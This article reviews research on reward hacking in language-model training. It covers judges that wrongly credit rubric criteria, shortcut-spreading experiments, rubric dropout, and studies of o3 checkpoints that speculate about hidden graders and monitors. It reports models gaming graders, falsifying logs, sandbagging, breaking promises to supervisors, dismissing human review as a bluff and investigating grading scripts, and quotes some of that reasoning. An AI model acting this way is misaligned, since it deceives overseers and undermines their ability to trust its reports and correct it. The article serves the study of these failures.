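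A model can also raise its score without meeting the criteria if the judge wrongly marks them as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. For both medical and science questions, they trained the model Qwen2.5-7B once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three still stronger models from different companies, which took no part in the training, then graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

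Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The difference came from how many mistakes the judge made, not from secrecy, since the model trained without seeing the rubric in all four runs.

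The outside judges make mistakes too, but a separate test supports their verdict. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, though the weak judge's scores were still rising. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that a judge had wrongly marked as met by type of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 35 per cent the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training.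 Training may have reinforced whatever mistakes the judge happened to make, since a model that had worked out the judge's greatest weakness might have concentrated on it.

Another of their measurements separates learning the rubric from learning the judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected the answers it wrote, and calculated how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. At first, training made these answers more likely, as if the model were learning criteria it had never read. With the weak judge, this progress stopped or reversed at about the time the outside judges' scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores rose almost to the end. The model seems to have kept learning what the judge would accept after it stopped getting closer to the rubric's criteria.

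### A checker that reads two digits out of twelve

With a real rubric, it is hard to be sure which answers are right, so Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used a task where they could be certain. Their paper, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and must replace each with a pair of digits given in a table. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the checker tests only the last two.

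Each question also contained a hint that ended in the correct two digits but had a mistake somewhere in the first ten. A model that copied the hint would pass the check with a wrong answer. Moya and colleagues first trained a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of examples, of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent copied the hint and 40 per cent would fail the check. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using GRPO, for 20 rounds, or 320 answers in all.

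On new questions, the share of answers that passed the check rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five repetitions had the same result. But the model's examples already included the shortcut, and every question supplied the hint. The experiment is good evidence that training can spread a shortcut, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would find one.

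The checker rewarded correct answers and copied hints equally, so it may seem odd that copying displaced correct work. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this in an idealised, perfectly smooth version of training. Let G stand for correct answers, H for wrong answers that pass and N for answers that fail, and let *q* be the share of passing answers that are wrong. For each kind of answer, *s* is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely. The share *q* grows when

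(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* |*s*_H − *s*_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour shortcuts over correct answers. The second reflects how often the shortcut already appears among the rewarded answers. The more often it does, the more training pushes towards it.

If a model can give only three answers, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for each, the first term is −1 and the second is 2*q*. The shortcut therefore spreads if it makes up more than half of the passing answers. In the digit experiment it started at 56 per cent. Real models don't have a separate parameter for each answer, so the threshold of one half doesn't hold in general. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the shortcut spread from a starting share of 30 per cent.

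Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record. The record contains the questions, the answers and the checker's verdicts, all of which would be the same if every passing answer were correct. Someone has to supply more information, as auditors did by examining hospitals' records. When the researchers fully checked a random quarter of the passing answers and trained the model against the wrong ones, 95.2 per cent of its final answers were correct. This took about 72 checks per run.

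Models can also find a shortcut by reading about it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solutions or program bugs in files that models could access while playing text games. When models played ten word-guessing games in a row, they often played several before first opening the solution file, and after that they almost always used it again. Unlike the digit model, these models had to recognise the opportunity and remember it, because their parameters didn't change between games.

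### Choosing the best of five answers

A principal can also use a rubric without further training, by asking the model for several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This is a weaker form of the same process, and in one small test it made the results more honest.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that nobody could honestly complete as requested. Each requires a conclusion that the few documents supplied don't support. One requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents contain no trials of prevention. An honest answer explains that they give no basis for a figure. But when a language model was asked to write a rubric for the task, it included a criterion that gave full marks for an answer of 0.0 per cent, apparently treating the absence of trials as proof that the drug never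 works. An answer that made the same mistake scored 100, while the honest one scored 36.

In their main test, Qin and colleagues showed each rubric to a capable model, Claude Opus 5, and told it to write the highest-scoring answer it could, whether or not it was honest. They counted the rubric as exploited if the answer made claims the documents didn't support and scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 tasks, Claude Opus 5 exploited 8 to 26 per cent of rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36 to 98 per cent.

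A smaller test used no attacker. For 18 of the 45 hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers normally, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. The chosen answer made unsupported claims in five of the 18 tasks (27.8 per cent), compared with an expected 44.4 per cent if one of the five answers had been picked at random. Picking by rubric score reduced the rate of such dishonesty by 16.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.6 to 30.0).

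In the five tasks where selection failed, no rubric could have picked an honest answer because there were none. In the other 13, the rubric never chose a dishonest answer over an honest one, though it could have done so up to 8 per cent of the time if ties had been broken differently. The model's own habits caused the remaining failures.

The difference between the 27.8 per cent and the attacker's 36 to 98 per cent does not isolate the effect of hiding the rubric, because the tests differed in other ways. The attacker was a different model and had instructions to ignore honesty. The small test used fewer than half of the hard tasks and counted every dishonest answer, including those that no rubric had encouraged. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have to give the same attacker the same instructions with and without the rubric.

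Other results suggest that seeing a flawed rubric helps an attacker. The attacker exploited a generic rubric, which asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, on 64 per cent of the hard tasks. It exploited the detailed rubrics from seven of the eleven models at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a detailed criterion exactly which unsupported claim to make. Yet when they based the rubrics on their own list of what each task's documents supported, the attacker exploited none of the 45, even though it could read them. This comparison somewhat favours the accurate rubrics, because the researchers used the same list to decide which answers were dishonest.

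The exact percentages also depend on which model checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 attacks. With the scores unchanged, the models counted 33, 76 and 67 per cent of the attacks as successful exploits.

A rare shortcut is much more likely to appear during training than in a selection from five answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a shortcut that the judge overrates. A group of five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps with 512 answers each, or 153,600 answers, so the shortcut would appear about 150 times even if it never became more common. Training also makes the shortcut more likely to recur each time it earns a high score. Qin and colleagues tested neither larger samples nor training, so their result is compatible with the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues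 found.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

If a fixed rubric becomes less reliable as training continues, a developer might try changing it at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Rubric Dropout*. At each step, they removed a new random share of a question's criteria and scored the answers on the rest. They used the same criteria for all the answers in a group so that GRPO could compare them fairly.

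GPT-4o-mini was the judge during the training of Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72 per cent. The table compares this run and a similar one in science with runs that dropped criteria from the rubric. The last column shows the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

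| Subject | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's highest score | Its average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

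Dropping criteria from the rubric made little difference to the best score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Smaller models mostly gained less, and in medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria left the model slightly worse off than dropping none.

### What explains the gain?

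Drawing the criteria at random doesn't change an answer's average score. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75 when judged on all four. If the judge uses only two criteria, drawn at random, there are six possible pairs. The answer scores 1 on the three pairs that leave out the criterion it misses and 0.5 on the three that include it, so its average is still 0.75.

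A model that tried to maximise its average score would therefore have no reason to write a different answer. Uncertainty about the score also can't deter a model that never predicts it. If the method works, it must be because of how training uses the scores.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropping criteria at random works by making the reward for narrow shortcuts noisier. Suppose each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped. One answer beats its rivals on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats them on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. Both lead by 2 on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's usually stays close to 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A noisier signal may slow learning, so shortcuts that satisfy one criterion might spread more slowly than broad improvements. They call this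 an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The paper's calculation stops before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That step suggests another explanation, though this is an inference from the method, not a finding of the paper. Suppose GRPO compares only two answers. After the division, the better answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference between them. If the better answer meets three of the four criteria and the other meets two of the same three, the full rubric always gives the better answer +1. If two criteria are drawn at random instead, the better answer leads in half of the draws and ties in the rest, so its average falls to +0.5. If the other answer meets none of the criteria, the better answer leads in every draw and still averages +1.

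Dropping criteria would thus weaken the average push towards narrow advantages but barely change the push towards broad ones. This would happen even if the model knew about the draw in advance, so the benefit wouldn't come from opacity. The push towards real improvements that affect only one criterion would also weaken, so the method would help only if shortcuts are usually narrower than real improvements.

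Some of Yang and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, and a shortcut that satisfies all of them is not narrow. With three versions and a 50 per cent chance of dropping each, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers grouped similar criteria and dropped whole groups, scores from the stronger judge improved further, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, in all six combinations of subject and model size that they report.

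Slower learning alone is a less likely explanation, because the models trained with dropout scored almost as well on the full training rubrics as those trained without it, or better. In medicine, when each model had 40 per cent of criteria wrongly credited, the stronger judge gave 31.3 per cent to the model trained with half the criteria dropped and 28.5 per cent to the one trained on the full rubric.

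Chance is harder to rule out, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every version only once. They repeated one version, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, while the single run with the full rubric averaged 23.2, so the first run suggests a gain of 3 points and the second suggests none. The largest reported gain from dropping half of the groups, 2.8 points, also comes from this model, but it is measured against the weaker of these two runs. Compared with the better run, dropping groups would have looked slightly worse. The 7-point gain in science is the most convincing result, because it is more than twice the difference between the two runs, but it also needs repeating. A run that kept the full rubric and added an equal amount of random noise to the scores would help show whether the noise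 or the choice of criteria matters.

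## Language models that guess at a grader they cannot see

A language model can learn from a hidden rubric without ever thinking about it. But newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some use it to speculate about how they will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, measured how often this happened during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons this way. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which published the study on its alignment research blog.

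They compared *checkpoints*, copies of the model that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this part of the training to make the model more capable, and had not yet given it any safety training.

### How the study counted guesses

Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. The name comes from tabletop games, where players sometimes use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's broad definition includes reasoning that is wrong, and reasoning by a model that hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or working for a real user. In one transcript, the model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while it works out how its answer might be scored. The definition excludes only cases where the task itself supplies all the available information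 about the grader or overseer.

The study used capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally, and alignment tests, which gave the model an opportunity to deceive or disobey. In one alignment test, the model fills in a private survey that helps decide what powers it receives, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse those powers if the answers look too power-seeking. In another, it records readings above a required limit and can falsify the log. A third gives the model an impossible programming task to see whether it will claim to have finished.

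An automated monitor read the model's reasoning and flagged metagaming. For five of the alignment tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya added narrower measures, such as whether the model brought up an overseer who wasn't mentioned in the task. They chose these five for technical reasons, so averages across them don't represent alignment tests in general.

The flagged reasoning varied widely. On the impossible programming task, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after submission and catch its workaround. In the log test, it guessed that another language model might judge how believable its answer was, or that "the training environment may evaluate based on presence of certain keywords". Some guesses led it to behave well. In a question-and-answer test that told it not to write code, it considered writing code anyway, but decided that a monitor would see the code run and concluded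 that it should obey.

### More guessing as training went on

Early in this stretch of training, the model remarked in 2 per cent of its attempts at the alignment tests that it might be in an alignment test. By the end it did so in 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The figure for the capability tests stayed at zero, so the model had not started to call every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

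When researchers later asked the model to tell real transcripts from tests, it was not significantly better at this than before. This suggests it had become more inclined to bring up tests without getting better at recognising them.

In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Length therefore can't explain the increase there, although a model that writes more might mention graders more often for that reason alone.

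The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for overseers that the task had not mentioned. The researchers found these uses only by reading many transcripts themselves. In the five alignment tests, the model wrote "Redwood", apparently meaning the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI".

In the survey test, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn a reward, but its rate of misbehaviour started high and ended at about the same level.

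### Reversing the incentive

The question-and-answer test provides the best evidence of what the guessing responded to. In the normal version, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score *below* the same threshold would block it. Underperforming, or *sandbagging*, would therefore help the model get deployed only in the first version.

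Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of evaluation awareness. This awareness rose significantly during training in the normal version, but not in the reversed one. The model was told about the evaluation in both versions, so a growing ability to spot evaluations can't explain the difference. What the model stood to gain or lose must have affected how much it reasoned about the evaluation.

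The version in which high scores block deployment also gives the model more to work out, because answering correctly conflicts with getting deployed. The model may need to think about the evaluation just to decide what to do. When low scores block deployment, answering correctly serves both aims. The experiment can't show whether the extra reasoning is a response to this conflict or reflects an interest in exploiting the test. The reasoning also seldom led to sandbagging, which happened in only 1.7 per cent of attempts at the late checkpoint.

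### Why a hidden grader invites guesses

If the instructions for a programming task allow two designs but the hidden tests accept only one, a model that picks at random passes half the time. A model that uses clues in the task to infer which design the tests accept might pass 80 per cent of the time, and training would then reinforce that reasoning along with the answer. The reasoning would not improve the pass rate if the developer published which design the tests accept.

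The model in this example is only trying to find out which design the developer wants, which isn't gaming. But the same habit can lead a model to shortcuts. If it concludes that the hidden tests use only small inputs, it has no score-based reason to make the program work on large ones.

A model also loses nothing by speculating for a few more sentences, unless its developer penalises long reasoning, whereas a fish vendor who misjudged the inspectors paid a heavy fine. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about graders is useful in so many tasks that heavy reinforcement learning will tend to produce it in any sufficiently capable model.

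One of the study's authors said in an online discussion that the researchers saw almost none of this reasoning in very simple programming tasks, in single questions that asked for research ideas, or in tasks where the user had explicitly permitted each unusual step. In about 100 variants of the last kind, the model speculated at length in only one, which asked it to write a realistic phishing email for a training course. These observations are informal, but they fit the idea that models guess more when the task doesn't make clear what will count as success.

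The study didn't compare hidden graders with published ones, so it can't show how much of the guessing is due to opacity. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because thoughts about how to score well don't count as metagaming when the task fully describes the grader. Publishing the rule would therefore reduce metagaming partly by definition.

Models sometimes investigate a hidden grader as well as speculating about it. Højmark and colleagues report that checkpoints of o3 looked for grading scripts or tried to read them in up to a third of attempts at tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk,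 Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have done so mainly because they wanted to understand how a scorer worked.

### When the guess is wrong

In the Kenyan experiment, people's wrong guesses about the hidden formula may have protected the principal. A language model's wrong guesses can be more harmful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions. The model correctly recognises that it is being tested but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience, so it follows the instructions in order to pass. In some of the sandbagging transcripts, the model decided that the test must be measuring cunning and deliberately answered badly to demonstrate it, although the researchers couldn't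 confirm that this reasoning caused the behaviour.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is being monitored. If it behaves well only because it expects a monitor to catch it, it may misbehave wherever it believes nobody is watching, such as where it thinks privacy rules prevent anyone from keeping logs. If it wrongly believes a monitor is present, it will behave better than it otherwise would, so its developer will learn less about what it would do unobserved. Correct guesses can be worse for the developer. If a company turns every misdeed it catches into a new test and trains the model until it passes, the misdeeds that survive will tend to be those the company doesn't catch.

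Højmark and colleagues point out that more training usually corrects a model's mistaken beliefs about what a grader rewards. But a model that fails an alignment test because it misjudged the grader may pass the next one by revising its guess, without becoming more honest.

A follow-up experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tested what o3's checkpoints did when instructions conflicted with a hint about the reward. The user asked for one kind of number, odd or even, and a data field in the prompt suggested the other kind would score higher. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It did not follow the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It also followed hints written in a programming language so obscure that it had to decode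 them one character at a time.

The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some attempts after the researchers said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also did so when they said that almost every answer would be audited. When they said that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions, the model often reasoned that this was a bluff. The researchers did read some of this reasoning, and in one attempt the model had written that "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review".

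The experiment doesn't show why the model pursued the reward. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one reader argued that only a model that mainly pursues a high score on the current task would take such obvious bait, since a model with longer-term plans would avoid exposing itself. The post's author replied that nothing in the training so far had taught the model to avoid looking misaligned, and that it might correctly expect no serious consequences for taking the bait. If so, a model with either motive could have behaved this way.

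### What remained after safety training

OpenAI gave the model safety training before releasing it. The next table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3 on three of the alignment tests. Misbehaviour means falsifying the log in the first test and sandbagging in the second. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't give a misbehaviour rate for the third.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
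|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The apparent success on the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for the reasons OpenAI intended, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to tell these apart. Results on the sandbagging test moved in the opposite direction, and the released model's reasoning suggests that it was at least partly trying to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities.

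Some evidence suggests that models think about graders without saying so. In tests Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training attempts it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. If safety training makes models mention graders less, a count based on what they write will fall even when they continue to guess about the grader.

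This also makes it risky to train a model directly against metagaming, because the model may learn to hide it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore want to check other detection methods against models' reasoning while models still write it down.

The behaviour also appears in models newer than o3, which is now several generations old. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw similar increases in more recent training runs. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about such matters more often than GPT-5.5 on evaluation and training tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on verbalized metagaming.

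Guessing at an unseen grader appears to be rare in real use. Manual checks confirmed it in about 1 in 10,000 conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal programming traffic, and in about 3 in 10,000 replies in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates can't be compared because they involve different models and units. Like the other figures, they also miss anything the models didn't write down.

### What the transcripts can show

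Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself. They found that successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments during the period they studied, even as the guessing increased. They also found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous character, as models in some other experiments have done after training on bad behaviour. They study metagaming because a model would need this kind of reasoning to get around monitoring or training, and because metagaming makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

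A critic on the forum LessWrong objects to the concept of metagaming because a model sees only the text of its prompt, which doesn't show what counts as part of the task. Two people might set the same programming task in the same words, one regarding any thought about grading as an intrusion and the other expecting the model to consider how its work will be judged, as part of doing the task well. To find out which kind of task it has, the model must think about the person who wrote it, and this can already count as metagaming. The critic concludes that the label partly describes what researchers hoped a model would think about, and adds that the study doesn't seem to include the instructions given to the monitor.

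The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late checkpoint had to say, yes or no, whether a quoted test question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model tried at length to work out who wrote the question and what they meant, and to remember which dataset it came from. The critic finds this reasonable because the question is ambiguous and is itself about testing. The critic had to look up the original paper to find the expected answer.

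One of the study's authors replied that the study had included this unusually confusing case to show how tangled the reasoning could become, and that the critic had skipped clearer ones. In other transcripts, the model reasoned about monitoring and rewards even though its task was ordinary and mentioned neither. The author denied that the study treated such reasoning as misbehaviour, but agreed that the definition was loose and that the example had needed more explanation. The critic apologised for the essay's tone, but not for objecting to the concept.

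The critic and the author disagree less about whether models respond to graders. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but says they hardly ever cheat in everyday work and that researchers need to explain both. The author replied that other users regularly see reward hacking in ordinary programming. Both accept that behaviour depends on the setting, which is consistent with the low rates of metagaming in OpenAI's samples of real use.

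The critic is right that a rate such as 62.1 per cent doesn't measure how much improper reasoning a model does, because some of what the monitor flags may be a sensible attempt to understand the task. The objection is weaker against the increase during training, because the early and late checkpoints faced the same tests, and ambiguous prompts alone can't explain why the later ones guessed more. The objection also matters less for experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader and observe what it does, since these don't require deciding which of its thoughts are part of the task.

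## Language models given opposite beliefs about their grader

A reward-seeking model can be hard to tell from one whose goal is to help, and its written reasoning doesn't reliably show which it is. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved on the same tasks.

Nobody trained or rewarded the copies during these tests. In ordinary training, a model's beliefs about the reward and the rewards it has received change together, so it is hard to tell which affects its behaviour. These tests were designed so that only the beliefs differed.

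### Teaching a model something false

The researchers began by describing an imaginary world, such as one in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that put text in double quotation marks. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. In one, an engineer reviews a colleague's code on video and explains that solutions in the style the grader rewards pass 96 per cent of its quality checks. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict what comes next in these documents, just as it had first been trained on ordinary text. Researchers call this *synthetic document finetuning*.

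The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on that information. If they had, the model that read them might have imitated the examples, and its behaviour would not have shown whether it was optimising for a high score.

Changing one belief at a time gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns that its grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required a certain programming style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style.

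The final method therefore gives each copy two conflicting beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes, and the other learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that use double quotes, the measure is

*R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − *R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double).

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

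### Trying the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They did this before measuring a model whose aims were unknown, because a sound method should detect whom each version was trained to please.

The method mostly gave the expected results. On short programming problems, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. That version and the one trained to please the leadership gave the expected result on all four kinds of task. The version trained to please users did so on only one. On the other three, it still leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The original model had leaned further that way, so training had moved the model towards users,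 though not far enough, and the method detected this change. This suggests that the method is better at showing how a model has changed than at identifying whom it follows.

The researchers also asked the models directly what each party preferred. The version trained to please the leadership was right about the leadership nearly every time, but right about European law only 27 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with only the documents about the law, it was always right about the law. It could therefore learn what the law preferred, but often answered wrongly when it had also learned a conflicting preference of the leadership. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's, on the grounds that the leadership would want that.

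### Breaking a promise to finish a task

The most striking results come from o3 checkpoints taken early and late in the stretch of training in which metagaming increased. In one test, the model must write a program that it can finish only with a particular editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, which a supervisor will grant only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and report that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

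One copy of each checkpoint learned from the documents that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
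| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With 300 attempts, chance could move each figure by at most about 6 points either way, so it can't explain the late checkpoint's gap. A wish to obey the leadership can't explain it either, because the copy that broke its promise 87 per cent of the time believed the leadership wanted honesty, while the copy that nearly always kept its promise believed the leadership wanted the task finished.

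Before reading the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that it rewards honesty made a large difference, perhaps because the model already assumed that graders reward finished work, as most of those in its training presumably did. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. This would lower both figures in a row of the table, but it wouldn't by itself explain a difference between them.

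In some attempts, the late checkpoint wrote down its reasons. In one, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the tests would fail unless it finished the program. It decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway, writing, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

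In the test that tempts the model to falsify a log, changing the model's belief about the grader also made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

Both tests force a choice between honesty and finishing the task, and the documents described dilemmas much like the one about the promise. Conflicts this sharp may be rare in ordinary work, and a belief about the grader would then affect fewer decisions. Neither checkpoint had received safety training, whereas the released o3 had, and it almost never falsified the log.

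Knowing what earns a high score can also make a model behave better. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty depended on that belief and might disappear wherever the model thought the grader rewarded something else.

### Programming styles that nobody needs to care about

A promise involves values that a model may have learned elsewhere. To measure the grader's influence separately from those values, Højmark and colleagues also used three choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors.

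The documents set four parties against one another in pairs. The parties were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law, which served as a comparison because a model has little reason to think about it while programming. With six pairs, three styles and two directions, the researchers needed 36 copies of each checkpoint. They copied four checkpoints, making 144 copies in total, and tested them on 14 kinds of programming task.

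They measured the gaps in *log-odds*, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of answers in a given style. This prevents a style from seeming unimportant only because the model almost always or almost never uses it. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as about 1, and so does a rise from 88 to 95 per cent, where the share has less room to grow.

On average across the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever of the other three parties opposed the grader. The gaps between those three changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to anyone whose preferences it had read about.

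The gap grew most clearly on short Python problems and the promise task. On longer programming exercises, the estimated probability that it had grown at all was only 60 to 81 per cent, depending on the opposing party. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The estimated probability that the average across all 14 tasks increased was close to 100 per cent, but this estimate accounts only for the uncertainty from the limited number of answers. The researchers trained each combination of beliefs once per checkpoint and used the same copies for every task, so chance variation in training one copy could affect many of the results. To check how much this might matter, they trained one combination five times on a smaller model, and the rates differed by 4 to 6 points. The five sets of documents shared more than 80 per cent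 of their contents, so completely separate sets would probably have produced larger differences.

### Knowing a preference and thinking of it

A later checkpoint might also seem more interested in the grader because it recalls the documents more often. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preference when asked, but they didn't always mention it while programming. On ten of the tasks, in the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents about 1 per cent of the time, and the late one about 11 per cent. When they mentioned any party's preference, it was almost always the grader's.

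To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly. The grader's advantage still grew during training. But this check used few answers, because it excluded about 99 per cent or more of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, and half a dozen of the 14 tasks dropped out.

It is also unclear whether more frequent recall is a rival explanation or part of the same change, because a model that wants a high score has a reason to keep the grader in mind. Either way, knowing what earned a reward affected the model's behaviour less when it didn't recall this during the task.

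### After training that rewarded cheating

If optimising for a score makes a model more responsive to its grader, a model that has learned to cheat for a score should be especially responsive. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both had learned to alter the tests.

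Højmark and colleagues gave the same documents to the original models and to versions that had learned to cheat. On short problems where a program could build a list in either of two ways, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Each copy gave about 1,000 answers.

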